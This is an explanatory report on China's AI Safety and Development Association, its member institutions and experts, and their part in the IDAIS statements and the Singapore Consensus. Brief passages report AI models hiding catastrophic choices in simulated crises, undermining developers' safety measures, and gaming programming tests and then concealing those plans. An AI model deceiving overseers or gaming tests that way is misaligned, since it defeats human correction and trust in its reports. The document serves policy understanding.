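# The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) and its overlap with IDAIS and the Singapore Consensus

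## What is CnAISDA, and what counts as an overlap?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks that represents China in exchanges with other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members launched it in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Several of the people closest to it also take part in two less formal international efforts, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and the Singapore Consensus. IDAIS is a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists sign joint statements. The Singapore Consensus is a report on research priorities that grew out of scientific meetings in Singapore.

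The United States and China have had few official conversations about AI risk, so a scientist involved in both CnAISDA and either IDAIS or the Singapore Consensus may be able to pass ideas between them. How much the scientist can convey depends on what CnAISDA is and how closely they are tied to it.

### AI safety institutes and China's absence from their network

An AI safety institute (AISI) is a government-backed body charged with studying and reducing risks from AI. Some institutes concentrate on present harms such as privacy violations, others on catastrophes such as an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure or a loss of human control over advanced systems. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025),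 a study of CnAISDA's origins, reports that the British institute had a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Both institutes test advanced models for risks such as dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, a group of governments agreed to link their institutes in an international network. China attended but did not join the pledge. The US Commerce Department first convened the network in San Francisco in November 2024. The network then had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended individual sessions.

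*What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, reports three guesses by observers about why China was absent from the network. Chinese bureaucracy may have moved slowly, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Beijing may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. Members used the network for joint testing and technical research, and DigiChina concluded that the lack of a Chinese institute had at least partly kept China out of that work.

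*Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, an October 2024 survey from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identified five Chinese bodies that already did work similar to an AISI's. Four of them now belong to CnAISDA or sit inside one of its members. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai were meanwhile competing for the national role. In September 2024, Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, showed a slide at the United Nations that presented a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as a rough equivalent of an AISI. Months of rumour followed before the official announcement at the Paris summit.

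### Eight institutions under one name

CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, each of which stayed independent. Canada, France and India had also built their institutes as networks. Singer and colleagues see a domestic advantage in this design, because it spared the Chinese government from choosing among rival institutions. The table groups the eight founding members much as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* did. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that convenes discussions on AI safety, also takes part in IDAIS. The last column shows where seven leading figures, introduced below, hold posts.

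| Member | Kind of institution | Leading figures with a post there |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Xu Wei, Fu Ying |
| Peking University | University | None of the seven |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | Research institute | Zeng Yi |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed laboratory | None of the seven |
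| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Zhou Bowen |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | State-backed laboratory | Andrew Yao |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank under the industry ministry | Wei Kai |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | Think tank under the industry ministry | None of the seven |

The membership appears stable. A July 2026 news item from the Institute for AI International Governance, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), lists the same eight members, but introduces them with "including", so there may be others. Two obvious candidates were missing from the original list: the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng Yi directs, and a similar group in Shanghai. CCID is an unusual member because it coordinates industry bodies such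 as the China Semiconductor Industry Association and has little record on AI safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide support services or represent the development side of the network's mission.

CnAISDA is centered at Tsinghua University, where it has its address and telephone number and where many of its best-known people are based. Its Chinese name uses the word *wangluo*, which means "network" rather than "association", and puts development before safety. Singer and colleagues suggest that the English order may have been chosen to stress safety to foreign audiences.

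CnAISDA mainly gives foreign institutes one Chinese body to deal with. As of June 2025, it showed few signs of taking on domestic duties such as testing models, though its members do test them. CAICT runs an evaluation platform, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a benchmark that covers whether models help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A foreign institute that wants to compare test results would therefore need to work with a member, and CnAISDA could introduce them.

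### Government ties, staff and money

The organisers claimed official backing from the start. Xue Lan's Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua stated in *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) that Chinese research institutions had founded the network with the government's support and that it would represent the Chinese side in dealings with AISIs. No official had yet publicly confirmed this.

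Huo Fupeng directs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency. In July 2025, he confirmed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government", according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference. Singer and colleagues had suggested a month earlier that the NDRC might be the sponsor. Huo's remark is consistent with that suggestion but doesn't prove it, and it leaves open whether the support includes money, a formal mandate or a duty to report to someone.

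A year later CnAISDA still had no visible authority over AI developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a July 2026 briefing on the planned AI talks between Washington and Beijing, classes it as an "emerging technical network" with a stake in AI governance alongside the ministries and security services. The briefing also finds that Beijing lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of frontier models. CAISI, the American counterpart, is similarly weak, since it cannot block a model's release and tests models only by voluntary agreement. But CAISI has its own evaluators and agreements with the leading American developers, and there is no record of anything comparable at CnAISDA.

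In June 2025 Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget. The same three researchers repeated the finding that October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, so the two statements are one line of evidence, now more than a year old. CnAISDA has remained active since. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) cites CnAISDA's "About Us" page with an access date of 1 April 2026, so the website was still online then, and CnAISDA organised an event in Shanghai that July. Three of the event's four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes, as one would expect if the network still relied on its members' staff and money. The organisers' account of the event mentions no director, secretariat or budget. Whether CnAISDA has acquired any of these since late 2025 is unknown.

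### The people

Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He heads Tsinghua's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, its College of AI, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. He has been unusually blunt about extinction risk, telling a Shanghai conference in 2024 that humanity would "be eliminated" if it did nothing.

Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council, China's cabinet, chaired CnAISDA's launch in February 2025. He is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. As of March 2026, he also ran Schwarzman College, Tsinghua's international master's programme, according to the World Internet Conference (2026).

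Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks on AI and national security with American think tanks. She announced CnAISDA to foreign audiences at another event in Paris and in an English-language article in the *South China Morning Post*.

Zeng Yi is a professor at the Institute of Automation who works on brain-inspired AI and AI ethics. He has briefed the UN Security Council on AI risks and sat on the UN's advisory body on AI.

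Zhou Bowen is director and chief scientist of Shanghai AI Laboratory. His "45-degree law" holds that safety should advance in step with capability.

Wei Kai comes from CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. Xu Wei, Yao's deputy at the Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, co-wrote a 2025 study that tested twelve language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as war. Many of the models chose catastrophic actions and then tried to hide them.

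CnAISDA's website listed ten experts in February 2025, without giving their roles. Six can be identified with reasonable confidence: Yao, Xue, Zeng, Zhou, Wei and Xu. Published accounts don't identify the other four. None of them includes Zhang Ya-Qin among the ten, although he would be a natural choice as a Tsinghua professor, former president of Baidu and senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report*.

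Fu Ying's position is less clear. Singer and colleagues reported in June 2025 that the website did not mention her. In an October article in AI Frontiers, they described her as CnAISDA's main public spokesperson and then mentioned "other leaders" featured on the website, which could imply that she had been added. The June statement is safer to rely on because it is explicit.

### Track II and official talks

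In a Track II dialogue, experts from different countries talk without representing their governments. In Track I diplomacy, officials speak for their states. The United States and China held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where officials from the US National Security Council and State Department met officials from the Chinese foreign ministry. Concordia AI reported that Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for reviving that "Track 1 dialogue". Track II participants can speak more freely than diplomats and sign stronger statements, but they cannot commit anyone to act on them.

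Many meetings fall between the two. Officials may join the experts in a private capacity, an arrangement diplomats often call Track 1.5. A government may also host a meeting and leave the discussion to scientists, as Singapore did for the Singapore Consensus. The presence of officials shortens the path from idea to policy, but it may also make the experts more guarded. It does not by itself turn a scientific document into a government position.

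CnAISDA does not fit neatly into this scheme, because it claims to represent China but its known experts are professors, laboratory heads and think-tank researchers. Yao represents a body with acknowledged government support when he opens a CnAISDA event, but he signs IDAIS statements as a scientist. His signature therefore does not involve CnAISDA, even though his opinions are very likely the same in both roles.

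### Three strengths of overlap

An overlap exists when someone with a tie to CnAISDA takes part in IDAIS or the Singapore Consensus, and its significance depends on the kind of tie.

The best evidence of overlap is the participation of one of the ten experts named on CnAISDA's website, because the network has chosen to present these people to foreigners as its own. But the list doesn't give their duties, and the fullest descriptions of the list date from 2025.

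The next category is participation by a public spokesperson, and it contains only Fu Ying. She ranks below the named experts because she has no published post in CnAISDA. However, she is a former vice foreign minister who explains the network to the world, and in practice she may matter more to it than several of those experts.

Employment by a member institution is much weaker evidence of overlap. Research scientists from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a CnAISDA member, signed the statement from the July 2025 IDAIS meeting. But the laboratory also builds multimodal models and works on AI for science, and there is no record that these signatories were involved in CnAISDA or reported back to it. The problem is even larger at Tsinghua, which employs thousands of people. If employment by a member were enough, almost any international AI meeting attended by a Tsinghua professor would count as contact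 with CnAISDA.

Rank matters somewhat within this weakest group, because Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, can direct a member institution's work and a staff scientist cannot. Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior Tsinghua figure, also belongs in this group unless he turns out to be one of the four unidentified experts.

IDAIS first met in October 2023, sixteen months before CnAISDA launched. An IDAIS signature from before the launch can show that CnAISDA later drew on people who already knew their Western counterparts, but it isn't evidence of CnAISDA's own work.

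## Who from CnAISDA took part in the International Dialogues on AI Safety?

CnAISDA's six identified experts have all taken part in IDAIS, and five of them have signed at least one of its statements. The sixth, Zhou Bowen, attended the 2025 meeting in Shanghai but did not sign its statement. Fu Ying, the network's spokesperson, signed three statements. But three of the five meetings took place before CnAISDA launched, so most of the known signatures are older than the network.

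### How the dialogues work

The scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting in October 2023. Bengio is a Canadian winner of the Turing Award, and Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Yao and Zhang were both from Tsinghua, where CnAISDA was later based.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that first meeting and later founded the Safe AI Forum, the nonprofit that runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. The Forum began in 2023 as a FAR.AI project. In May 2025, FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* that the Forum had become fully independent, with FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, on its board.

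Each meeting lasts two to four days. Participants discuss the risks in private, and Tsinghua University's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) called the Beijing meeting China's first high-level "closed-door forum" on the subject. The participants then draft a statement, and those who agree with it sign. Afterward, the scientists present it to people with more power to act on it. In Beijing and Shanghai, these were senior Chinese officials and technology executives. In Venice, they were a group of policymakers, as Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) recounts. The Chinese officials in Beijing responded to a text that the scientists had agreed on the day before, and there is no sign that the officials negotiated it.

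*AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting, compares IDAIS to the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. The two are similar in format because both are Track II dialogues.

A signature is better evidence than attendance because it links a person to a text. But the lists of signatories omit some attendees. According to Tsinghua University, more than 20 experts attended the first meeting and only some of them signed. The organisers only occasionally name attendees who didn't sign, usually when they are prominent.

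### Signatories and attendees

The table lists everyone with a tie to CnAISDA who is known to have taken part. The names for the first four meetings come from lists published by IDAIS. "Attended" means the organisers or hosts say a person was at the meeting, but the list of signatories does not include them. A dash means neither source records the person as present. For London, Tsinghua's accounts name only the four founding conveners, so the table leaves the other entries open.

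| Person | Tie to CnAISDA | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sep 2024 | Shanghai, Jul 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Named expert | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Xue Lan | Named expert | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | ? |
| Zeng Yi | Named expert | Signed | Signed | Signed | – | ? |
| Wei Kai | Named expert | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
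| Xu Wei | Named expert | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
| Zhou Bowen | Named expert | – | – | – | Attended | ? |
| Fu Ying | Spokesperson | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | ? |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Member institution (Tsinghua) | Signed | Signed | Attended | Signed | Signed |
| Zhang Hongjiang | Member institution (BAAI) | Signed | Signed | Signed | – | ? |
| Wang Zhongyuan | Member institution (BAAI) | – | Signed | Signed | – | ? |
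| Huang Tiejun | Member institution (BAAI, Peking University) | – | Signed | – | – | ? |
| Yang Yaodong | Member institution (Peking University) | – | Signed | Signed | – | ? |
| Tang Jie | Member institution (Tsinghua) | – | – | Signed | – | ? |
| Yang Chao | Member institution (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | – | – | Signed | – | ? |
| Lu Chaochao | Member institution (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | – | – | Signed | Signed | ? |
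| He Tianxing | Member institution (Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua) | – | – | Signed | Signed | ? |
| Fu Jie | Member institution (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
| Hu Naying | Member institution (CAICT) | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
| **Signatories with a tie, out of all signatories** | | 4 of 19 | 9 of 24 | 11 of 31 | 10 of 32 | ? |

The second column gives each person's tie after February 2025. Seven of the eighteen people in the table have no known IDAIS involvement after the launch. One of them is Zeng Yi, whose place on CnAISDA's website suggests a strong overlap, though the dates of his IDAIS involvement suggest a weaker one.

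Zhang Ya-Qin's entry for Venice is uncertain. He attended as a convener, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) features him prominently, but the list of signatories omits him, possibly by oversight. If he did sign, the Venice count rises to 12 of 32.

The Oxford meeting took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house outside the city. The participants released their statement on 31 October, just before the Bletchley Park summit. CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, published the text in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The signatories wanted governments to register powerful models and require independent audits. They also wanted any system that crossed certain red lines to be shut down immediately, along with all its copies. They called on leading developers to spend at least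 a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on government agencies to fund safety research in at least the same proportion. Later meetings returned to most of these ideas.

### Beijing, March 2024

The Safe AI Forum held the second IDAIS meeting with BAAI in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, eleven months before CnAISDA was formed.

The participants set out to turn the general idea of red lines into a list. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they proposed five:

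- No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.
- No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No system should substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
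- No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The last item protects the other four, since a regulator can't enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do.

The signatories also described how to enforce the list. Governments would register models and training runs above set thresholds of computing power or capability. An international audit would check whether national rules met a common global standard, and countries that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would have to prove that their systems do not cross the lines. The signatories repeated the Oxford demand that developers and government funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

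Nine of the 24 signatories, or 38 percent, came from institutions that later joined CnAISDA: four from Tsinghua, three from BAAI, and one each from Peking University and the Institute of Automation. The count includes Fu Ying because of her post at Tsinghua, although the list gives her no affiliation. Without her, the figure is eight. The nine make up more than two-thirds of the thirteen signatories who worked in China. The other four came from business, including the head of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, two major developers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* pointed out that neither company took on any concrete duty by signing, because the statement has no binding requirements.

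A signature may not exactly match the signer's personal views. Later that month Zhang Hongjiang, BAAI's founding chairman, publicly proposed spending at least 10 or 15 percent of AI research and development on safety, although he had just signed a statement calling for a third. Concordia AI noted that Zhang Ya-Qin's public proposals also fell short of a third. Xue Lan's public comments were closer to the text he had signed. In an interview nine days after the meeting began, he argued that countries should first agree on "bottom lines" for safety, because they share an obvious interest in keeping AI under control.

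It is harder to judge how seriously the Chinese government took the meeting. FAR.AI, which then housed the Safe AI Forum, reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that officials "expressed enthusiasm" when the scientists presented the proposal on the second day, but it did not name the officials. The Financial Times, in a report reposted by Today in the Markets, interpreted the officials' presence as tacit endorsement of the forum and its results. That interpretation is plausible, because senior officials do not usually meet foreign scientists without permission. But such permission suggests approval of the meeting more than of the five red lines, and the report of enthusiasm comes from the organisers.

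### Venice, September 2024

The third meeting, co-hosted by the Berggruen Institute, had the most signatories from future CnAISDA members, at eleven of 31, but their share was slightly lower than in Beijing.

After discussing what the red lines should be, the group considered how countries could enforce them. According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), "domestic AI safety authorities" were central to its proposals. These bodies would meet one another, agree on how to report incidents and prepare for emergencies, and require developers to make a strong case for safety before deploying the most capable models. The signatories also wanted research into ways for states to verify one another's safety claims.

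One session in Venice dealt with AI safety institutes, but China had no single institute to send. Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi, who later became CnAISDA experts, took part five months before the network appeared. They signed the resulting statement, as did Kwok-Yan Lam, who directs Singapore's institute. In the same month as the Venice meeting, Zeng showed his slide of a proposed Chinese counterpart at a United Nations event. Chinese groups were already competing for that role, and there is no evidence that the Venice discussions influenced the outcome. Singer and colleagues describe a slower process, in which years of contact with the international debate shaped the people who built CnAISDA.

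After Venice, Zhang Ya-Qin said that many governments, including China's, had used IDAIS statements as a reference in drafting policies and regulations. He is well placed to know, but he is also a founder of the series and gave no example.

### Shanghai, July 2025

The fourth meeting, on 22–25 July 2025, was the first after CnAISDA's launch five months earlier. Two CnAISDA members, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory, hosted it with the Safe AI Forum, but the organisers did not list CnAISDA itself as a host.

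The subject was deception and loss of control. The signatories cited cases in which existing systems had tried to undermine their developers' safety measures. Concordia AI observed that earlier IDAIS statements had described such dangers as largely in the future. Gu (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, a report on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, wrote that the scientists had concentrated on defining and governing risks in Beijing, while in Shanghai they focused on keeping advanced systems aligned with human intentions and under human control.

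The participants asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, including testing before release and monitoring before and after it. They also called for red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate the standards. This call continues the work of the Beijing dialogue but puts more weight on checking compliance. Finally, they wanted investment in systems that are safe by design, so that developers would no longer have to add protections afterwards.

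Ten of the 32 signatories (31 percent) came from CnAISDA member institutions. Six had posts at Tsinghua, three of whom also worked at the Qi Zhi Institute, two came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two came from CAICT. Without Fu Ying, the count is nine. The share was lower than in Beijing mostly because more foreigners signed. Among signatories working in China, it barely changed, from nine of thirteen in Beijing to ten of fifteen.

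Zhou Bowen did not sign, although he directs one of the host institutions and the organisers named him as a prominent participant. Only two of his research scientists signed. It is not known why he did not sign. Signatories did not have to attend in person, since Bengio took part remotely and signed.

After the discussions, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing. The organisers again did not name the officials. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and Turing Award winner, had other, better-documented meetings around the same time. According to Concordia AI, he, Yao and two American technology executives met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member. Hinton later met a vice minister of science and technology. Official summaries of both meetings mention AI safety only in general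 terms.

CnAISDA held its own session at the World AI Conference the day after IDAIS ended. Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue all spoke there after taking part in the IDAIS discussions.

### What changed between Beijing and Shanghai

Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zhang Ya-Qin are the only people with ties to CnAISDA who signed both statements, and all four are affiliated with Tsinghua.

No one from BAAI signed in Shanghai, including the three leaders who had signed in Beijing: its founding chairman, its current chairman and its director. BAAI hosted the Beijing meeting, which could explain why so many of its leaders signed there. Two of the three signed again in Venice, where BAAI was not a host. The US government put BAAI on a trade blacklist in March 2025, between the Venice and Shanghai meetings, but neither the organisers nor Concordia AI link this to BAAI's absence or give any other reason for it.

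Zeng Yi signed the first three statements but is also missing from the Shanghai list. The reason is unknown, and a scheduling conflict would explain his absence as well as anything political. CnAISDA had named him as one of its experts only five months earlier, so his absence doesn't show that he had distanced himself from the network. Yang Yaodong of Peking University, who signed in Beijing and Venice, is missing from the list too, and the reason is also unknown.

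By contrast, Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, and his colleague Hu Naying signed for the first time in Shanghai. Both also hold posts in the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, through which CAICT collects voluntary safety commitments from Chinese companies. By that July, 22 companies had joined. IDAIS gained two signatories who deal with developers and work for a think tank under the industry ministry. Nobody has publicly explained how they came to take part.

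Three of CnAISDA's named experts, Wei Kai, Xu Wei and Zhou Bowen, first appear at IDAIS after CnAISDA's launch. Xu works at the Qi Zhi Institute and Zhou heads Shanghai AI Laboratory, so both had an obvious reason to attend a meeting that their institutions were hosting. Half of the ten signatories from member institutions worked for one of these two hosts. Of the three newcomers, only Wei had no such tie, and one case is too little to show that CnAISDA helped choose who was invited.

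### London, April 2026

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society on 17–19 April 2026, according to Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which reprints the full statement. The Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it, so this time none of the hosts was a CnAISDA member.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) confirms that all four founding conveners signed. They include Yao, one of CnAISDA's named experts, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a senior figure at a member institution. It is unclear whether CAICT sent anyone again or BAAI returned. Calculating CnAISDA's share, as for Beijing and Shanghai, would require the other signatories' names.

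The subject had moved from AI systems that escape control to people who misuse them. The signatories predicted that within a year groups or individuals with few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities previously limited to states. They expected a similar but slower development in biology. They wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. These thresholds would be set in a legal compact, because the signatories did not think voluntary promises were enough. They considered delay especially important for models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot undo such a release.

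They gave the United States and China a particular responsibility to coordinate, and asked the leading AI countries to develop their own capacity to evaluate models for cyber and biological risks. In China, CnAISDA's members would do more of that work than the network itself.

The Safe AI Forum also stays in contact with Chinese researchers between the dialogues. In March 2026, a month before the London dialogue, Heide led a delegation to Tsinghua's College of AI for a seminar on AI safety with Yao and other experts. Tsinghua University describes this as an exchange between the Forum and the college and does not mention CnAISDA. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) describes a workshop that the Forum co-organised at Fudan University in Shanghai on 10 March. The Forum's Chinese partners for the workshop came from Fudan and Tongji, neither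 of which is a known CnAISDA member, so the Forum can evidently reach Chinese researchers without going through the network.

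## What part did CnAISDA's people play in the Singapore Consensus?

Five of CnAISDA's six identified experts contributed to at least one edition of the Singapore Consensus. Xue Lan helped plan the 2025 edition, and in 2026 he sat on the steering committee with Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen. Both meetings took place after CnAISDA's launch, but the network's name does not appear in either list of contributors.

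### The making of the 2025 report

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, organised the first meeting on 26 April 2025 with support from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, according to Singapore Conference on AI's *SCAI 2025*. More than 100 people from 11 countries attended. Some were probably already in Singapore for a machine-learning conference that drew about 8,500 people at around the same time.

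The participants started from a draft that a planning committee of eight had prepared, according to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). Two of the committee's members, Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin, were from Tsinghua. The other six were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark of MIT, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and Tegan Maharaj of Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The committee drew mainly on the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of AI risks that Bengio chairs and that 33 governments backed at the time. It also used research agendas from the British institute and from developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

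The organisers sent the draft to all participants, who commented in writing and in person over several rounds. Five coordinators handled the writing: three researchers from MIT and Mila, and two IMDA officials. The report came out on 8 May 2025.

Xue and Zhang therefore had a say in the text before most other contributors saw it. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI* (Teo, 2025), Singapore's digital minister thanked the committee for shaping the programme, but no published account separates one member's contribution from another's. Xue also knew the hosts. A month earlier, he had co-hosted a lecture at Tsinghua by IMDA's chief executive, according to *Singapore’s IMDA Chief Executive Delivers Keynote on “Navigating the AI Frontier”* (2025), a news item from I-AIIG, the institute he heads.

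The Singapore Consensus lists the participants who contributed and sets out points of "broad consensus" among them, but nobody signed it. Being listed is therefore weaker evidence of a person's views than signing an IDAIS statement.

### Three research areas and an argument for sharing

Song and colleagues divide technical safety research into three areas. One of these, risk assessment, means finding out how severe and how likely a harm is. For example, researchers might compare how well people carry out a cyberattack with and without an AI system's help. This area also covers the secure facilities that outside auditors need. Ideally, these would prevent the auditor from copying the model and the developer from finding out which tests the auditor ran.

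The second area, development, is about building systems that behave as intended. Engineers have to specify what they want, design a system that does it and verify the result. Even specifying what they want is difficult. In one case, a model passed programming tests without solving the underlying problems, and when its developer trained it not to plan such tricks, it learned to hide the plans.

The third area, control, begins once a system is in use. It includes monitoring the system, intervening when something goes wrong and preparing society for disruption.

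The Singapore Consensus leaves out AI policy, so people from rival countries can agree on it more easily than on the IDAIS statements, which call for governments to register models and enforce red lines.

The Singapore Consensus makes one political argument, which is that rivals can share some safety research because it brings little competitive advantage. Companies and countries compete to build powerful AI, but everyone suffers if an AI system causes an accident or helps a criminal. The paper compares this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but cooperate on aviation safety. The work that rivals could share includes risk thresholds, standards for managing risk, and some methods of evaluation and verification.

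The argument is weakest for tests of dangerous capabilities. Song and colleagues want countries to warn one another when a new system could help criminals worldwide, but they concede that methods for drawing out more dangerous capabilities may be too sensitive to share. A good test often depends on such methods, since a weak attempt to draw out a capability may miss it. Singer and colleagues report a related concern among American officials that technical cooperation with China could inadvertently improve capabilities with military uses.

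Two months before the meeting, CnAISDA had made similar proposals in a document it shared at its launch in Paris. It called for scientific consensus on risks and red lines, early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, and international exchange of safety research and tools. Xue could therefore support the Singapore agenda without departing from the network's stated position. The similarity doesn't show that CnAISDA influenced the report, because IDAIS had already made several of these proposals in its statements.

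### A scientific meeting with a government host

The Singapore meetings have closer ties to governments than a pure Track II dialogue does. A minister opened the 2025 meeting, IMDA officials helped coordinate the writing, and staff of several national AI safety institutes took part. Teo told participants she hoped their work would feed into a roundtable of digital ministers a month later.

Participants in an intergovernmental roundtable on digital trust acknowledged the report as an important document for future discussions, according to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore (ATxSG) Government-to-Government Roundtable*. This recognition by officials does not commit any government to fund or share anything.

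No one in either list of contributors represents a Chinese ministry. The closest are two 2026 contributors from CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry.

### CnAISDA's people in the two editions

The table covers CnAISDA's six identified experts, its spokesperson Fu Ying, and everyone else who appears under a member institution.

| Person or institution | Tie to CnAISDA | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
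| Xue Lan | Named expert | Planning committee | Steering committee |
| Andrew Yao | Named expert | – | Steering committee |
| Zhou Bowen | Named expert | – | Steering committee |
| Xu Wei | Named expert | Contributor | Contributor |
| Zeng Yi | Named expert | Contributor | – |
| Wei Kai | Named expert | – | – |
| Fu Ying | Spokesperson | – | – |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Member institution (Tsinghua) | Planning committee | Steering committee |
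| Other Tsinghua staff and researchers | Member institution | Dong Ting, Huang Minlie, Li Xiaojian, Wang Jingyu, Xu Rongwu | – |
| Other Shanghai AI Laboratory staff | Member institution | Lu Chaochao, Wang Jingren | Hu Xia, Meng Ling Yu, Shao Jing, Xu Jia |
| BAAI staff | Member institution | Dai Juntao | – |
| CAICT staff | Member institution | – | Hu Naying, Liu Bo |
| Other Chinese Academy of Sciences staff | Possibly a member institution | Fan Jinyu | – |

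In 2025 this makes 13 people out of roughly 110, or 12 if Fan Jinyu works outside the Institute of Automation, the only part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that belongs to CnAISDA. Zhang Hongjiang, who is probably the BAAI founding chairman of the same name, also contributed, but the table leaves him out because he is listed under a company and a foundation instead of BAAI.

Eight of the 13 came from Tsinghua. One of them, Dong Ting, is a fellow at the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which Fu Ying leads. Dong spoke on the risk assessment panel and joined the discussion of the report, according to CISS's *DONG Ting Attends 2025 Singapore Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). She is the closest link between Fu Ying and either edition, but the article describes her only as a CISS fellow and does not mention CnAISDA.

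BAAI's Dai Juntao contributed in Singapore alongside researchers from American companies and universities, a month after the US blacklisted BAAI. The listing restricts trade and technology transfer but, as AI Frontiers pointed out, does not forbid non-commercial contact, though it may still discourage it. Singapore had also worked with BAAI on adversarial testing of AI models. The blacklist alone therefore can't explain why BAAI was absent from the IDAIS meeting in Shanghai that July, or why nobody from BAAI appears in the 2026 report.

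### The 2026 edition

The second meeting, on 18–19 May 2026, again had more than 100 participants, this time from 13 countries. The organisers published the results in July as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

They kept the three research areas but made society's resilience to AI failures and misuse a separate fourth area, because incidents over the previous year had shown that prevention was not enough. They also added a companion report on AI agents, systems that can act on their own. It sets out ten principles, including that an agent should have only the access it needs and that people should be able to interrupt it.

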